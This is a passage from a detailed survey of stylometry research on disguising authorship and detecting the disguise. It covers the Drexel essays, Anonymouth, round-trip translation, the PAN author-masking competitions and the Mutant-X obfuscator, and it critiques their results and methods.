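These percentages rest on few writers. With 20 candidates, the attributor correctly identified roughly six of the 21 control writers and one of the 27 who obfuscated. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in fifty, so the effect of obfuscation is probably real, especially as the results for the original 45 writers point the same way. The 4.3% in the table is below the chance level of 5.0%, but the difference amounts to a fraction of one essay, so it is not evidence that obfuscation actively misleads the attributor.

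The evidence that imitation works is weaker. With 15 candidates, the attributor identified about seven of the 21 control writers and three of the 17 imitators, a gap that chance would produce about one time in four. Translating text into Japanese and back reduced the number of control writers identified from about six to about four.

The small numbers may also explain why imitation worked better than obfuscation in 2012 but worse in the new data. Wang and colleagues suggest that some people are better at disguise than others, and that it may be easier to sound like McCarthy when narrating a day in the third person than when describing a neighborhood to a college. Another possible explanation is the design of the 2012 study. A third-person story is further from scholarly prose than a description of a neighborhood is, so the stories might have been harder to attribute even if the volunteers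 had not tried to imitate McCarthy.

### Translation after neural networks

Wang and colleagues think round-trip translation is worth reconsidering. Google switched from statistical to neural translation in 2016, and the translated text now mostly kept its meaning. For example, translating "Since I live in a large city, my neighborhood is extremely diverse" through German and Japanese and back into English produced "I live in a big city, so my neighborhood is very diverse".

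Machine translation had improved less as a disguise than the readability of its output suggests. Translating essays through Japanese cut the support vector machine's accuracy from 65% to 46% in 2012, a relative drop of 29%, and from 36.6% to 23.6% with ten candidates in the new study, a relative drop of 36%. The two studies used different feature sets and writers, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest a large improvement. With 20 candidates, accuracy on translated essays was still nearly four times chance. Translating through German as well as Japanese seemed to make the disguise slightly worse, but the difference amounts to about one writer.

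Translation left some sentences unchanged, including "It is a really perfect place to live", though fewer with Japanese than with German. Spelling mistakes caused more trouble. The translator left "optomistic" in the final English, where it could identify a habitual misspeller, and turned "footbal" into "foot bales". A writer should therefore correct the spelling first. They should also use a translator that runs on their own computer, because sending a secret document to an online service may reveal more than its style would.

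### What neither side was allowed to do

The new essays date from the spring of 2019, before ordinary writers could easily ask a language model to do the rewriting. The participants earned a few dollars and had nothing to lose if the attributor identified them, so someone with a job at stake might take more care. The participants also never saw the attributor's results, so they couldn't revise a disguise that had failed.

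The attributors were just as restricted, since they had learned only from undisguised writing. But the Drexel writers tended to change their prose in the same way, using shorter words and sentences. An analyst could measure that shift in disguised essays collected from other people and allow for it when comparing a suspicious text with the candidates' known writing. The analyst could at least learn to recognise that a text was disguised, which the Drexel researchers also attempted in 2012.

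## Detecting the disguise, and software that coaches the writer (2012)

The Drexel writers' disguises were so alike that an analyst might recognise a disguise without recognising the writer. In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (2012), Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt trained a classifier to do this. Their laboratory had also just released Anonymouth, a free program that suggests changes to a text so that attributors no longer recognise its writer.

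### What disguised texts have in common

The idea came from research on lying. Inventing something takes more mental effort than reporting it, and the effort is supposed to show in the wording. One experiment had found that people who lied in emails wrote simpler sentences and used words with fewer syllables. Afroz and colleagues expected that hiding a style, though not the same as lying, would take a similar effort and affect the wording in similar ways.

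Unlike an attributor, this classifier had to learn what disguised texts by many authors have in common. It sorted passages by 68 people, twelve of the original volunteers and 56 paid writers, into ordinary writing, obfuscation and imitation. Afroz and colleagues tried three feature sets: 707 Writeprints-style features, 20 cues from research on lying (such as counts of tentative words, emotional words and pronouns), and the nine simple measurements from 2009.

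The table gives the results as F-measures, which combine precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of passages assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall (R) is the share of passages in that class that the classifier finds. The F-measure equals 2PR/(P + R).

| Features | Ordinary | Imitation | Obfuscation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writeprints (707) | 98.0% | 85.0% | 89.5% | 96.6% |
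| Lying cues (20) | 95.7% | 75.3% | 59.9% | 92.0% |
| Simple measurements (9) | 94.5% | 48.0% | 43.0% | 89.0% |

The 96.6% accuracy overstates how well the classifier detected disguise. Judging by the scores, about seven in eight passages were ordinary, so a program that always answered "ordinary" would be right about 87% of the time. The detection rates for the two disguises are more informative, and they were still good with the largest feature set, when the classifier found 86% of the obfuscated essays and 83% of the imitations. When it was trained only on writing from the twelve original volunteers, it found six of their twelve obfuscated essays.

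In practice the false alarms may matter more. The best classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary passages. If a company used it to screen 10,000 messages, ten of them disguised, it would catch eight or nine of those and wrongly flag about 150 others. The true false-alarm rate is probably higher, because the ordinary passages in the test often came from the same documents as training passages.

### A trace of disguise, or of the assignment

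In the Drexel data, each kind of disguise had its own topic (a neighborhood or a day in the writer's life), so a classifier could score well just by recognising the topic. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt listed the shared topics as a problem with their data in a December 2011 talk, *Deceiving Authorship Detection Tools to Write Anonymously*.

Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, gave a general reason for suspicion. They found that the cues other researchers had reported for lies, fraud, fake reviews and trolling often contradicted one another. People lying about a friendship or about their views on abortion used "I" less, but writers of fake hotel reviews used it more. Fake praise contained extra positive words and fake complaints extra negative ones. Even in the experiment on lying emails, the liars wrote more complex messages in the second half, though that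 result wasn't statistically significant.

Gröndahl and Asokan concluded that deception leaves no stylistic trace that holds across subjects, and that successful classifiers had mostly learned the content of one collection. They thought obfuscation in general probably leaves no trace either, though an analyst who knows a particular method may recognise it. They didn't discuss the 2012 detector's scores, but the words that were most useful for detection make it possible to test their objection.

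For imitations, those words include "he", "she", "her" and "herself", which anyone needs to narrate a day in the third person. For obfuscated essays they include "near", "lots" and "theres", and the writers also used more "I", "my", "there" and "are". Someone describing their street will write sentences like "there are lots of shops near my house" whether or not they are disguising their style. A few others, such as "cuz", "alot" and "havent", look like attempts to sound careless, but they could also come from people typing quickly into a web form for a few dollars.

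Afroz and colleagues answered that the classifier did about as well without content words, and they considered function words independent of topic. But "she" and "there" are function words, and the assignments changed how often people needed them. They also answered that their attributors could recognise the same writers across documents on varied topics. That isn't strong evidence either, since the attributors had usually been trained on other passages from the same documents.

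A better test of the detector trained on the Drexel essays is to try it on disguises from elsewhere. Afroz and colleagues collected the winning entries from two parody contests, 18 imitations of Ernest Hemingway and 15 of William Faulkner, on subjects the entrants had chosen themselves. The detector flagged 57% of them. Afroz and colleagues did not report how often it flagged genuine Hemingway and Faulkner, so it may have been detecting imitation or just fiction. They also trained a new classifier on the contest entries and genuine excerpts, and it recognised imitations with an F-measure of 88.6%. But that task is close to ordinary authorship verification, because the classifier only had to learn how Hemingway and Faulkner write.

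The control essays in the 2026 replication would allow a more direct test, since a detector of disguise should pass them as ordinary.

The objection seems right about this detector's headline score, and the claim that the detector works generally is weak. But Gröndahl and Asokan's broader conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Most of the work they reviewed concerns lies, where the writer changes the content and the style changes only as a side effect, if at all. Someone hiding their style changes it directly, and untrained people know few ways to do that. A detector could work for one group of writers and one kind of text without working everywhere. Programs that rewrite text leave patterns of their own, which later detectors looked for by measuring how predictable each word was.

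### The Damascus blog

The detector failed on the most elaborate disguise that Afroz and colleagues tested. In 2010 Thomas MacMaster, a 40-year-old American, started a blog called "A Gay Girl in Damascus" in the name of Amina Arraf, a Syrian-American lesbian. Journalists interviewed "Amina" by email, and when a supposed cousin announced that Syrian police had abducted her, the US State Department investigated. MacMaster had been practising since 2006 by posting as Amina in an online group on alternate history, where he also posted as himself.

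The detector labelled all the group posts ordinary. It flagged only 14% of the blog passages, which Afroz and colleagues put down to random error. An ordinary attributor did better on the blog. Choosing among three styles (MacMaster as himself, MacMaster as Amina, and his wife, Britta Froelicher), it assigned 54% of the passages to MacMaster as himself. But it assigned none of Amina's group posts to him.

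Afroz and colleagues took this to mean that a false style is hard to keep up for long. They may be right, but two of the three choices were the same man, and the researchers included the couple because other evidence had already pointed to them. Amina's account used MacMaster's address, and the blog used Froelicher's photographs. The test doesn't show whether style would have identified him among a hundred suspects.

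### When being noticed is enough

The detector has no list of candidate authors and looks for features that disguised texts share, so it can't identify which of 20 employees wrote a letter. Labeling a whistleblower's unsigned letter "disguised" reveals little, since everybody already knows the writer is hiding. But the label does give the analyst a reason to distrust an ordinary attributor and try something like unmasking instead. Afroz and colleagues hoped that separating out disguised texts would help later methods identify their authors.

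Detection does more damage to writers who have to seem sincere, such as fake reviewers or people posting as someone they invented, because they lose credibility once readers suspect a disguise.

Detecting a disguise can also identify a person when each writing sample comes from a known person. If an employer asks each of 20 employees for a page of writing to compare with a leaked memo, and one page looks disguised, the employer knows who handed it in. But if the detector wrongly flags 1.5% of ordinary pages, there is about a one in four chance that it will flag at least one employee even if all 20 wrote normally.

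### How Anonymouth sets its targets

McDonald, Afroz and colleagues (2012), in *Use Fewer Instances of the Letter "i"*, described the first version of Anonymouth, and *Anonymouth Revamped* (2013) describes the second. The program was a working version of the kind of tool that Kacmarcik and Gamon had imagined, and it ran in a loop:

1. The writer loads the text to disguise, other samples of their own writing, and documents by at least three other people.
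2. JStylo, an attributor from the same laboratory, measures the features of every document and shows how strongly the text points to the writer.
3. For each feature, Anonymouth groups the authors' values into clusters and chooses the center of one cluster as the target.
4. The program suggests edits that would bring the text nearer to the targets. The writer makes some of them and runs JStylo again, until the result looks safe.

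According to Le and colleagues, each cluster's score is the number of values in it multiplied by the gap between its center and the writer's usual value, and the cluster with the highest score is chosen. Suppose a writer averages 24 words per sentence, while five other people average about 18, three about 28 and two about 14. If the gap is treated as a distance, the scores are 5 × 6 = 30, 3 × 4 = 12 and 2 × 10 = 20, so the target is 18 words. The rule favors values that are far from the writer's own and shared by many other people. The second version also tried several complete sets of targets on the classifier and kept the set that hid the writer best.

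### Advice that nobody could follow

The first version showed writers the raw features, including runs of letters, and told them to use more or fewer of each. The title of the 2012 paper is an example of such an instruction. The developers soon found that these suggestions made the program "completely unusable". A program can count letters for the writer, which gets around part of the difficulty Juola and Vescovi had pointed out, but the writer still has to find another way to say the same thing.

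Changing one feature of the text could also change others, as it would have in the *Federalist Papers*. For instance, using more complex words raises the average number of syllables, so a writer could meet one target while moving further from another. The 2013 version therefore suggested alternative wordings, along with words to add or remove.

The New Republic asked the developers to disguise some famous passages. At the end of *The Great Gatsby*, the boats "borne back ceaselessly into the past" disappeared and the sentence became "and so we'll continue". In the *Middlemarch* passage, "pride" became "Price", and "the ambition of a huckster's daughter" became "a desire of only floozy women". Novels are an unfair test, since rewording does less harm to a whistleblower's memo. But the passages suggest how easily people introduce errors of meaning when they edit to mislead a classifier. The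 magazine printed no results on whether an attribution method still recognised the authors.

In McDonald and colleagues' user study, 80% of participants hid their authorship from an attributor that used a limited feature set and a fixed collection of other authors' texts. According to Le and colleagues, the feature set was the nine simple measurements from 2009. These are among the easiest features to change on purpose, because splitting long sentences and choosing plainer words shifts several of them at once.

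The disguises failed against larger feature sets because participants had edited only until one attributor stopped recognising them, which left most of their other habits in place. They also found it hard to rework their existing writing. The study showed that feedback helps against a known attributor, but this is of little use to a writer who doesn't know which attributor will be used.

Le and colleagues then found a way to use Anonymouth's targets to identify the writer. An analyst who has the same collection of documents can repeat the clustering and work out which targets the program would have set for each candidate. Although the clustering starts at random, it usually produces nearly the same clusters. The disguised text should lie closest to its real author's targets. In a test with ten candidates, the real author was among the closest two in 14 of 32 cases, compared with about six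 by guessing. As a defence, Le and colleagues proposed choosing the target cluster at random. Keeping the writer's reference collection secret also offers some protection, because the attack needs it.

Anonymouth fell out of use, probably because it took so much work for an uncertain benefit. Writers had to collect documents by other people, install a particular version of Java and edit by hand through repeated rounds, with no assurance that the result would fool any attributor except JStylo. Gröndahl and Asokan objected to its dependence on particular collections and classifiers, and thought the manual work ruled out large-scale use. Technical problems may also have contributed. One person in the online discussion *Stylometry & anonymity on the network* reported being unable to run the program without errors.

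### Traces of the translator

Round-trip translation spares the writer this work. Caliskan and Greenstadt (2012), in *Translate once, translate twice, translate thrice and attribute*, examined what other traces it leaves in the text. They used Google's or Microsoft's translator to translate 126 undisguised passages by 13 of the Drexel volunteers through German, Japanese or both, and back into English.

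A classifier identified which of two companies' software had translated a text 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was about 99% for texts that had gone through Japanese alone or through Japanese and German. Each translator has preferred wordings, as a person does, and much of the difference between the two was in their function words.

Caliskan and Greenstadt also reported that an attribution method identified the original author of 91.5% of the translated passages and 97.6% of the untranslated ones, against a chance level of 7.7%. Accuracy fell to 78% for Microsoft's translations through both languages. They concluded that translation doesn't hide an author's identity.

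That figure is probably too high. The attributor was trained on the original English passages, and Caliskan and Greenstadt don't mention leaving out the original of the passage being tested. If they left it in, the training data included an earlier wording of the same text, which a real analyst wouldn't have. The attributor got every passage right after Microsoft's translation through Japanese but did worse on untranslated text, which suggests that the originals were left in. The figure is also probably too high because Caliskan and Greenstadt chose their features by trying many combinations and keeping the best.

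Studies disagree about whether round-trip translation hides authors. Of the seven that Gröndahl and Asokan compared, three reported that it did, three that it didn't, and one was unclear. In one of the successes, by Day and colleagues, translating text into Spanish and back once cut attribution accuracy from 54% to 6%, and using Chinese instead cut it to 10%. However, a classifier could identify the intermediate language with at least 90% accuracy.

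An analyst who knows the method can run each candidate's samples through the same translator and train an attribution classifier on the output. Caliskan and Greenstadt trained theirs only on the original English, so they did not test this attack.

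## The PAN author-masking competitions (2016 to 2018)

Studies of round-trip translation may have disagreed partly because each team chose its own texts and attributors. PAN could compare automatic obfuscators on equal terms. It began as a workshop in 2007 and has run shared tasks since 2009. In a shared task, the organisers set a problem, teams write software to solve it, and the organisers run every program on the same data. PAN keeps the programs on a platform called TIRA, so they can be run again years later.

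From 2013 to 2015, PAN had run an authorship verification task. Teams submitted 49 programs, called verifiers, and 44 still worked and could be used to test obfuscators. In the author-masking task, a team's obfuscator received two or more texts by one person and had to rewrite one of them so that the verifiers would no longer match it to the rest.

The test set held 464 such problems: 14 from computer science textbooks, 100 from essays by language learners, 100 from horror fiction and 250 from the dialogue of plays. The organisers ran each verifier on the original texts and then on the rewritten ones, and calculated what share of its correct "same author" answers had changed to "different authors". They averaged this share over all the verifiers to measure safety in the first two rounds. People judged meaning and readability.

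### Synonyms, translation and averages

Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2016), in *Author Obfuscation*, reported on the first round, which drew three obfuscators.

The most cautious entry replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs by meaning, and used a language model to choose among them. It often left sentences unchanged. WordNet has no entries for words like "of" and "the", so even when the system found a replacement, it could not alter the habits that verifiers count most readily.

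Another program used round-trip translation through several languages in turn. This changed far more words, and the output was often gibberish.

The third came from students at Sofia University. Karadzhov, Mihaylova and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Being Average*, describe it along with a later version. A writer is recognisable because some measurements of their prose are unusual, so the program tries to make those measurements ordinary. It takes its idea of ordinary from PAN's practice texts and four books, among them *War and Peace* and a manual of surgery. It then measures such things as sentence length, punctuation, the variety of the vocabulary, and the share of function words, nouns and verbs, and edits the text in pieces of up to 50 words:

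- If the sentences are too short, it joins all those in a piece with "and", "as" or "yet" and scatters commas and semicolons. If they are too long, it cuts them at an "and".
- If there is too little punctuation, it puts commas before prepositions and may turn a question mark into "?!?".
- If the vocabulary is too varied or not varied enough, it swaps common words for synonyms or replaces rare ones with their dictionary definitions.
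- It corrects spelling mistakes or adds some.

Finally, it adds noise by switching between British and American spelling and by starting sentences with random connecting words. Some of the rules are crude. One is meant to turn "book of John" into "John's book", but the pattern that Karadzhov and colleagues published matches any word on either side of "of", so it would also turn "most of them" into "them's most".

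One test text contains the sentence "I am proud", followed by a vow about a secret love, "he shall never, never know it". The synonym program changed nothing. The translation program began its version with "I believe expensive". The averaging program, which fooled the verifiers most often in 2016, produced "myself 'm proud" and "he shall ever ever know it", damaging the grammar and reversing the vow.

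### Did averaging hide anyone?

Karadzhov and colleagues later noticed that their program often overshot its targets. It responded to whether a measurement was too high or too low but not to the size of the gap, so a text with slightly short sentences could end up with sentences of 50 words. On 205 practice texts, editing reduced the share of function words from 52% to 45%, when the target was 50%.

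Their figures suggest that the program may not have worked by averaging. They list eight measurements, averaged over the 205 texts. The gaps between these averages and their targets add up to 0.08 before editing and 0.17 after, so the edited texts as a group were about twice as far from the targets as the originals. Individual texts may still have moved towards the targets, since a group's mean can drift while its members draw together. But it is at least as likely that the program caused the verifiers to make errors by damaging the prose in ways that were new to all of them.

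The later version tracks the size of each gap and stops once the gap is closed. The gaps then add up to 0.06, and the sample sentences read better, though the wording that the lover "shall ever know it" remains. Karadzhov and colleagues did not test whether the new version still hid the author. If the verifiers had failed because of the damage to the text, repairing it may have reduced the protection.

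### Seven obfuscators compared

The 2017 round added two obfuscators. One transformed whole sentences, and the other was a neural network that takes a sentence as input and generates a new one. Two more followed in 2018. Kocher and Savoy, of the University of Neuchâtel, put readability first and used 20 safe-looking rules, such as replacing "very good" with "excellent" and "in fact" with "actually". The other team borrowed from the averaging program and made bolder changes, splitting and joining sentences and replacing words with others of similar meaning.

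*Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018* (Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues, 2018) compared all seven. The score in the table is a new measure of safety, shown as a percentage of a perfect obfuscator's score.

| Obfuscator | Correct matches reversed | New score | Readability (1 best, 5 worst) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformation (2017) | 45% | 43% | 2–3 | incorrect |
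| Averaging (2016) | 39% | 43% | 4 | incorrect |
| Translation chain (2016) | 37% | 27% | 5 | incorrect |
| Bolder rules (2018) | 35% | 32% | 3 | passable |
| Neural rewriting (2017) | 25% | 27% | 4 | incorrect |
| Cautious rules (2018) | 22% | 10% | 1–2 | passable |
| Synonyms (2016) | 15% | 19% | 2 | correct to passable |

No obfuscator did well on all three tests. Those that kept the meaning mostly did so by changing little, and the verifiers still identified the author. The sentence-transformation program is the most troubling for users because its output read fairly well but changed the original meaning. A whistleblower who didn't check every line could publish a false accusation.

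The grades for readability and meaning are rough, because one person assigned them after reading three texts from each obfuscator, plus spot checks. The bolder rules averaged 3, from grades of 1, 3 and 4, and the text with the best grade had hardly changed. The same program also deleted large parts of some originals, which makes an author harder to recognise. Kocher and Savoy's program lost marks for meaning because it put sentences in the wrong order, probably through a programming error.

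### A fairer way to score

The new score was the main change in 2018. Under the old measure, an obfuscator could gain a lot by fooling bad verifiers. If a verifier recognised only two same-author pairs, reversing one of them counted as a 50% success. Potthast and colleagues therefore gave points for each reversed answer according to three quantities, which they multiplied together:

- The verifier's effectiveness is twice its accuracy minus one, or zero if that is negative. Guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 1.
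- Its coverage is lower if other verifiers make the same mistakes. A verifier with one near-identical twin has a coverage of about a half.
- The pair's clarity is the share of verifiers, weighted by the first two quantities, that got it right before obfuscation.

Suppose a verifier is right 75% of the time, has one near twin, and changes its answer from right to wrong on a pair with a clarity of 0.8. The obfuscator earns 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 points. It loses the same amount if its edits change the verifier's answer from wrong to right.

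The weighting was needed because the 44 verifiers varied widely in quality. PAN did not retrain them for collections from other years, and some gave the same answer to every problem on the plays.

Potthast and colleagues wrote that the new measure left the ranking unchanged, but in their own figures the bolder rules overtook the translation chain and synonyms overtook the cautious rules. The order of the top two is also doubtful. The overall average puts sentence transformation first and the averaging program second, but the averaging program reversed more answers on each of the four collections taken separately. The separate figures come from fewer verifiers, which may explain the discrepancy. The two programs' new scores differ by only 8 points out of a possible 1,093, so it is safer to call them tied.

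Both measures miss information an analyst could use. Kocher and Savoy's rules reversed few of the verifiers' answers, but on the textbook problems they weakened the verifiers' ability to rank same-author pairs above different-author pairs more than any competing method did. The rules lowered the verifiers' confidence, but usually not enough to change the answer.

### Measuring how far a text has moved

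The competition's programs edited by rule and had no good criterion for stopping. Bevendorff and colleagues, three of whom had organised the competition, gave their 2019 obfuscator a target distance between texts and a penalty for each edit. It searches for the set of edits with the lowest total penalty that makes two texts by one person as different as texts by two people usually are.

The distance compares character 3-grams. Let P be the frequency of a 3-gram in the author's known writing, Q its frequency in the text to be disguised, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon distance is

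√( Σ P · log₂(P/M) + Σ Q · log₂(Q/M) )

where each sum runs over all the 3-grams, and a 3-gram with a frequency of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 for identical frequencies and √2, or about 1.41, for texts with no 3-gram in common.

In a hypothetical example, the known writing and the text to be disguised each contain only four 3-grams, two of them "upo" and two "the".

| Text to be disguised | "upo" | "the" | Distance from known writing |
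|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One "upo" replaced | 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Both replaced | 0 | 4 | 0.79 |

In the last row, P is 0.5 for both 3-grams, Q is 0 for "upo" and 1 for "the", and M is 0.25 for "upo" and 0.75 for "the". The first sum is 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.75), or 0.208. The second is 1 · log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415. The square root of their total is 0.79.

The second replacement adds more distance than the first. In general, removing a 3-gram adds the most distance when P/Q is large, meaning that the 3-gram is much more frequent in the author's usual writing than in this text. The obfuscator ranks 3-grams by this ratio and targets those with the highest values.

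The distance a disguised text needs depends on its length, because short texts contain few 3-grams and differ more by chance. Bevendorff and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of texts by different authors at many lengths and fitted a line through the medians. Their formula gives a target of about 0.93 for a text of 2,000 characters and 0.56 for one of 23,000. They also set higher targets for stronger disguises and lower ones for weaker disguises.

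### Searching for the cheapest edits

The program can make seven kinds of edit, each with a penalty based on the harm it is likely to do. The penalty is 40 for deleting a 3-gram, 30 for swapping two neighbouring characters, 10 for substituting a synonym, 6 for a more general word, 4 for a replacement that fits the surrounding words, 3 for a similar punctuation mark, and 2 for dropping a word that isn't needed in context.

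There are too many possible combinations to try them all, so the program uses A*, a standard search method that continues from the version with the lowest estimated total cost. The estimate assumes that the cost per unit of distance will stay the same as it has been so far. If edits with a total cost of 20 have raised the distance from 0.40 to 0.50 and the target is 0.56, the remaining 0.06 should add about 12, for a total of 32. At each step the program tries its edits on two occurrences of each of the ten best 3-grams, which produces up to 140 new versions, and keeps six at random.

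Bevendorff and colleagues compared this search with a greedy version that always makes the most effective edit, whatever the harm. On 41 same-author pairs, the search needed almost as many edits (a median of 145 against 148), but its median penalty for harming the text was 67% lower (1,968 against 5,960), mostly because it used milder edits.

The results were still far from publishable. In a science fiction story by Lester del Rey, the program changed "battleship" to "frigate", which is tolerable, but it also changed "a desperate effort" to "phi desperate effort" and "we had" to "w ehad". The output scored about 2.6 for quality by PAN's grading, which would have placed it among the three best entries. That grade is fairly generous given such errors, which would make a careful reader suspect tampering at once.

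### Results against unmasking and other verifiers

Each of the 41 pairs consisted of two texts of about 4,000 words. Unmasking, which repeatedly deletes the words that best separate two texts, still recognised 17 of the pairs after obfuscation, which is a lot for anyone who needs to stay hidden. When it answered only when it was fairly confident, obfuscation cut the number of pairs it recognised from 12 to 6. Editing 3-grams works better against unmasking than changing 14 words did in the *Federalist Papers*, because the edits affect many different words, about 205 in a typical text here.

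The obfuscator worked better against a verifier based on file compression. A compression program saves space by predicting the next character from the preceding ones, so two texts compress well together if they use similar sequences. Obfuscation makes the sequences less predictable. The verifier's accuracy fell from 71% to 55%, close to guessing, and it now missed nearly all the same-author pairs.

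Bevendorff and colleagues also ran 14 of the best PAN verifiers on the four competition collections. They measured each verifier by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random same-author pair a higher score than a random different-author pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Obfuscation lowered the average AUC by about 0.1 on three of the collections. On the plays, the largest of them, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.58.

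Some verifiers held up better than that average indicates. Four of the 14 still had an AUC above 0.70 on the obfuscated plays. One was the winner of PAN's 2015 verification task, a neural network that reads text character by character, which fell from 0.81 to 0.72. Another compares the most frequent words and fell only from 0.74 to 0.72. The obfuscator gives priority to removing 3-grams that are already scarce in the text, so it hardly changes those words. An average is a reasonable way to rank obfuscators, but a writer in danger has to evade the best verifier an opponent can find.

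The weakest results came from the horror fiction, where the average fell by just 0.03. These texts are longer, and the program stopped as soon as the whole text reached its target distance, so it could edit a few sentences heavily and leave the rest untouched. The collection also consists mainly of stories by H. P. Lovecraft and fan fiction, and the verifiers may have relied on differences between these that the obfuscator did not address.

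### Verifiers that could not reply

The 44 verifiers dated from 2015 or earlier, and nobody had trained them on obfuscated text. Potthast and colleagues call them "obfuscation-unaware" and say that obfuscators should eventually also have to withstand attempts to undo the disguise. The competition gave verifiers no chance to adapt to the obfuscators. PAN told the 2016 teams which four verifiers it planned to use and linked to their code, so a team could have tested its edits against them before submitting.

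A real analyst could have countered most of these programs. Anyone who saw "?!?", stray connecting words and 50-word sentences full of semicolons could guess that the averaging program had been used, then run it on each suspect's known writing. Even without the program, a verifier could correct the spelling and ignore punctuation and sentence length.

The 3-gram obfuscator leaves subtler traces, consistently making the 3-grams that the author normally favours rare. An analyst with several suspects could therefore look for the one whose favourite 3-grams are unusually rare in the text, much as Le and colleagues proposed for the *Federalist* edits. Bevendorff and colleagues recognised that a verifier built with knowledge of the method might reverse the greedy version, and they hoped that the more varied edits of the search version would make this harder. They tested their method only against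 verifiers built without knowledge of it. A follow-up by Bevendorff, Wenzel and colleagues, *On divergence-based author obfuscation*, also adapted unmasking to short texts.

The competition data would have been poor training data for a verifier meant to handle disguised writing. PAN obfuscated only texts from same-author pairs, because its measure counted only those. A verifier trained on the results could have scored perfectly by answering "same author" whenever a text showed signs of obfuscation. It would then have attributed any obfuscated text to whichever suspect an analyst compared it with. A fair test also needs obfuscated texts from different-author pairs.

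## Mutant-X and the attributors trained against it (2019 to 2022)

The PAN verifiers had no chance to adapt to the obfuscators, but between 2019 and 2022 a small group of researchers improved obfuscators and attributors in turn, mostly testing against their own earlier work. Zubair Shafiq and Padmini Srinivasan worked on all four of the group's papers, which start with an obfuscator called Mutant-X and end with attributors trained on its output.

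### A search by mutation

Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019), in *A Girl Has No Name*, built Mutant-X around a genetic algorithm, a search method that makes random variants of a solution, keeps the best ones and varies those again. Here each variant is a complete copy of the document with some of its words changed:

1. Put the original document in a pool.
2. Make five variants of every document in the pool, replacing 5% of the words in each with words of similar meaning. Proper names stay as they are.
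3. Combine some of the variants in pairs, by cutting both at a random point and swapping their second halves.
4. Score every version by how confident the attributor is in the true author and how close the meaning is to the original.
5. Keep the five best versions and go back to step 2.
6. Stop when the attributor names somebody else, or after 25 rounds.

Mutant-X runs this search 100 times for each document and returns the successful version that is closest to the original.

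The replacement words come from a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Antonyms are a problem because words like "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts. Mahmood and colleagues therefore re-sorted each word's neighbors with a dictionary of positive and negative words. This removed "bad" from the five nearest neighbors of "good", but it also removed "great" and "nice" and added "astonishing" and "unbelievable".

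The score in step 4 is

1 / (0.75 · C + 0.25 · (1 − M))

where C is the attributor's confidence in the true author and M is the METEOR score, a measure borrowed from machine translation. METEOR matches the words of two texts, accepting synonyms and different forms of the same word, and subtracts something for changes in word order. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same text. The weights make a fall of 0.1 in confidence worth as much as 0.3 of METEOR. A version with a confidence of 0.6 and a METEOR score of 0.9 scores 2.11, for example, and loses to one with 0.5 and 0.7, which scores 2.22. The search will give up a good deal of meaning for a little safety.

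Mutant-X repeatedly submits texts to the opponent's trained attributor and reads its confidence each time, which researchers call black-box access. It requires no knowledge of how the attributor works and no other writing by the author. At the published settings, it may try around 60,000 versions of a single document. An employer hunting for a leaker would not allow this, so in practice a writer would have to build a substitute attributor and hope that texts that fool it also fool the employer's, a property called transferability.

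### Results against a known attributor

The tests used essays by the paid writers in the 2012 study and posts from a large public blog collection. One attributor was a random forest that used the Writeprints-Static features and took a vote among 50 decision trees. The other was a neural network that took word embeddings as input.

| Texts | Candidates | Chance | Random forest, before and after | Neural network, before and after |
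|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 5 | 20% | 87% → 23% | 73% → 53% |
| Essays | 10 | 10% | 69% → 10% | 59% → 25% |
| Blogs | 5 | 20% | 93% → 69% | 97% → 85% |
| Blogs | 10 | 10% | 87% → 48% | 86% → 41% |

Mutant-X reduced the random forest's accuracy to about chance on the essays. The blogs were harder to disguise, perhaps because the attributors had 80 training posts for each blogger and only 12 passages for each essayist. Mutant-X lowered accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, compared with 14 for three of the best PAN obfuscators in the same tests. The essay figures are based on few texts, about 30 for the tests with five candidate authors and 49 for those with ten.

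Mutant-X also had better METEOR scores than the PAN programs (0.51 against 0.38 on average). Many of its substitutions are harmless, such as "infants" for "babies", but others are odd. It turned an "online reputation management toolbox" into a "wrench" and "If this is a fact" into "If this is a hunch".

Mutant-X did less well with human judges. In *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) compared it with PAN's averaging program and with their own paraphrasing program, ParChoice. They checked 81 sentences that all the programs had changed and accepted 32% of Mutant-X's versions, 44% of the averaging program's and 60% of ParChoice's. In 19 of the 81, Mutant-X had replaced a word with its antonym, such as "more" with "less" or "easier" with "harder". Gröndahl and Asokan were judging a rival to their own program, but antonyms are easy to recognize.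 METEOR scored Mutant-X above the averaging program on the same collections of essays, but it doesn't distinguish a wrong word that reverses a sentence's meaning from one that only sounds strange, because it treats both as unmatched words.

### The same texts before other attributors

Mahmood and colleagues then took the essays that Mutant-X had rewritten to fool the random forest, in the test with five candidate authors, and ran them through attributors that Mutant-X had never queried.

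| Attributor | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on obfuscated texts |
|---|---|---|
| The random forest that guided the search | 87% | 23% |
| Support vector machine, same features | 90% | 90% |
| Random forest, different features | 77% | 63% |
| Support vector machine, different features | 63% | 73% |
| Neural network | 73% | 77% |
| Random forest, same features, different list of authors | 100% | 100% |
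| Random forest, same features, fewer authors | 100% | 100% |
| Vote among the six unseen attributors | 93% | 90% |

The protection almost disappeared. Even an attributor of the same type with the same features was unaffected when it chose from a different list of authors, and a writer rarely knows whom else an investigator suspects. An analyst can easily use the vote in the last row as a defense by running several attributors and taking the most common answer.

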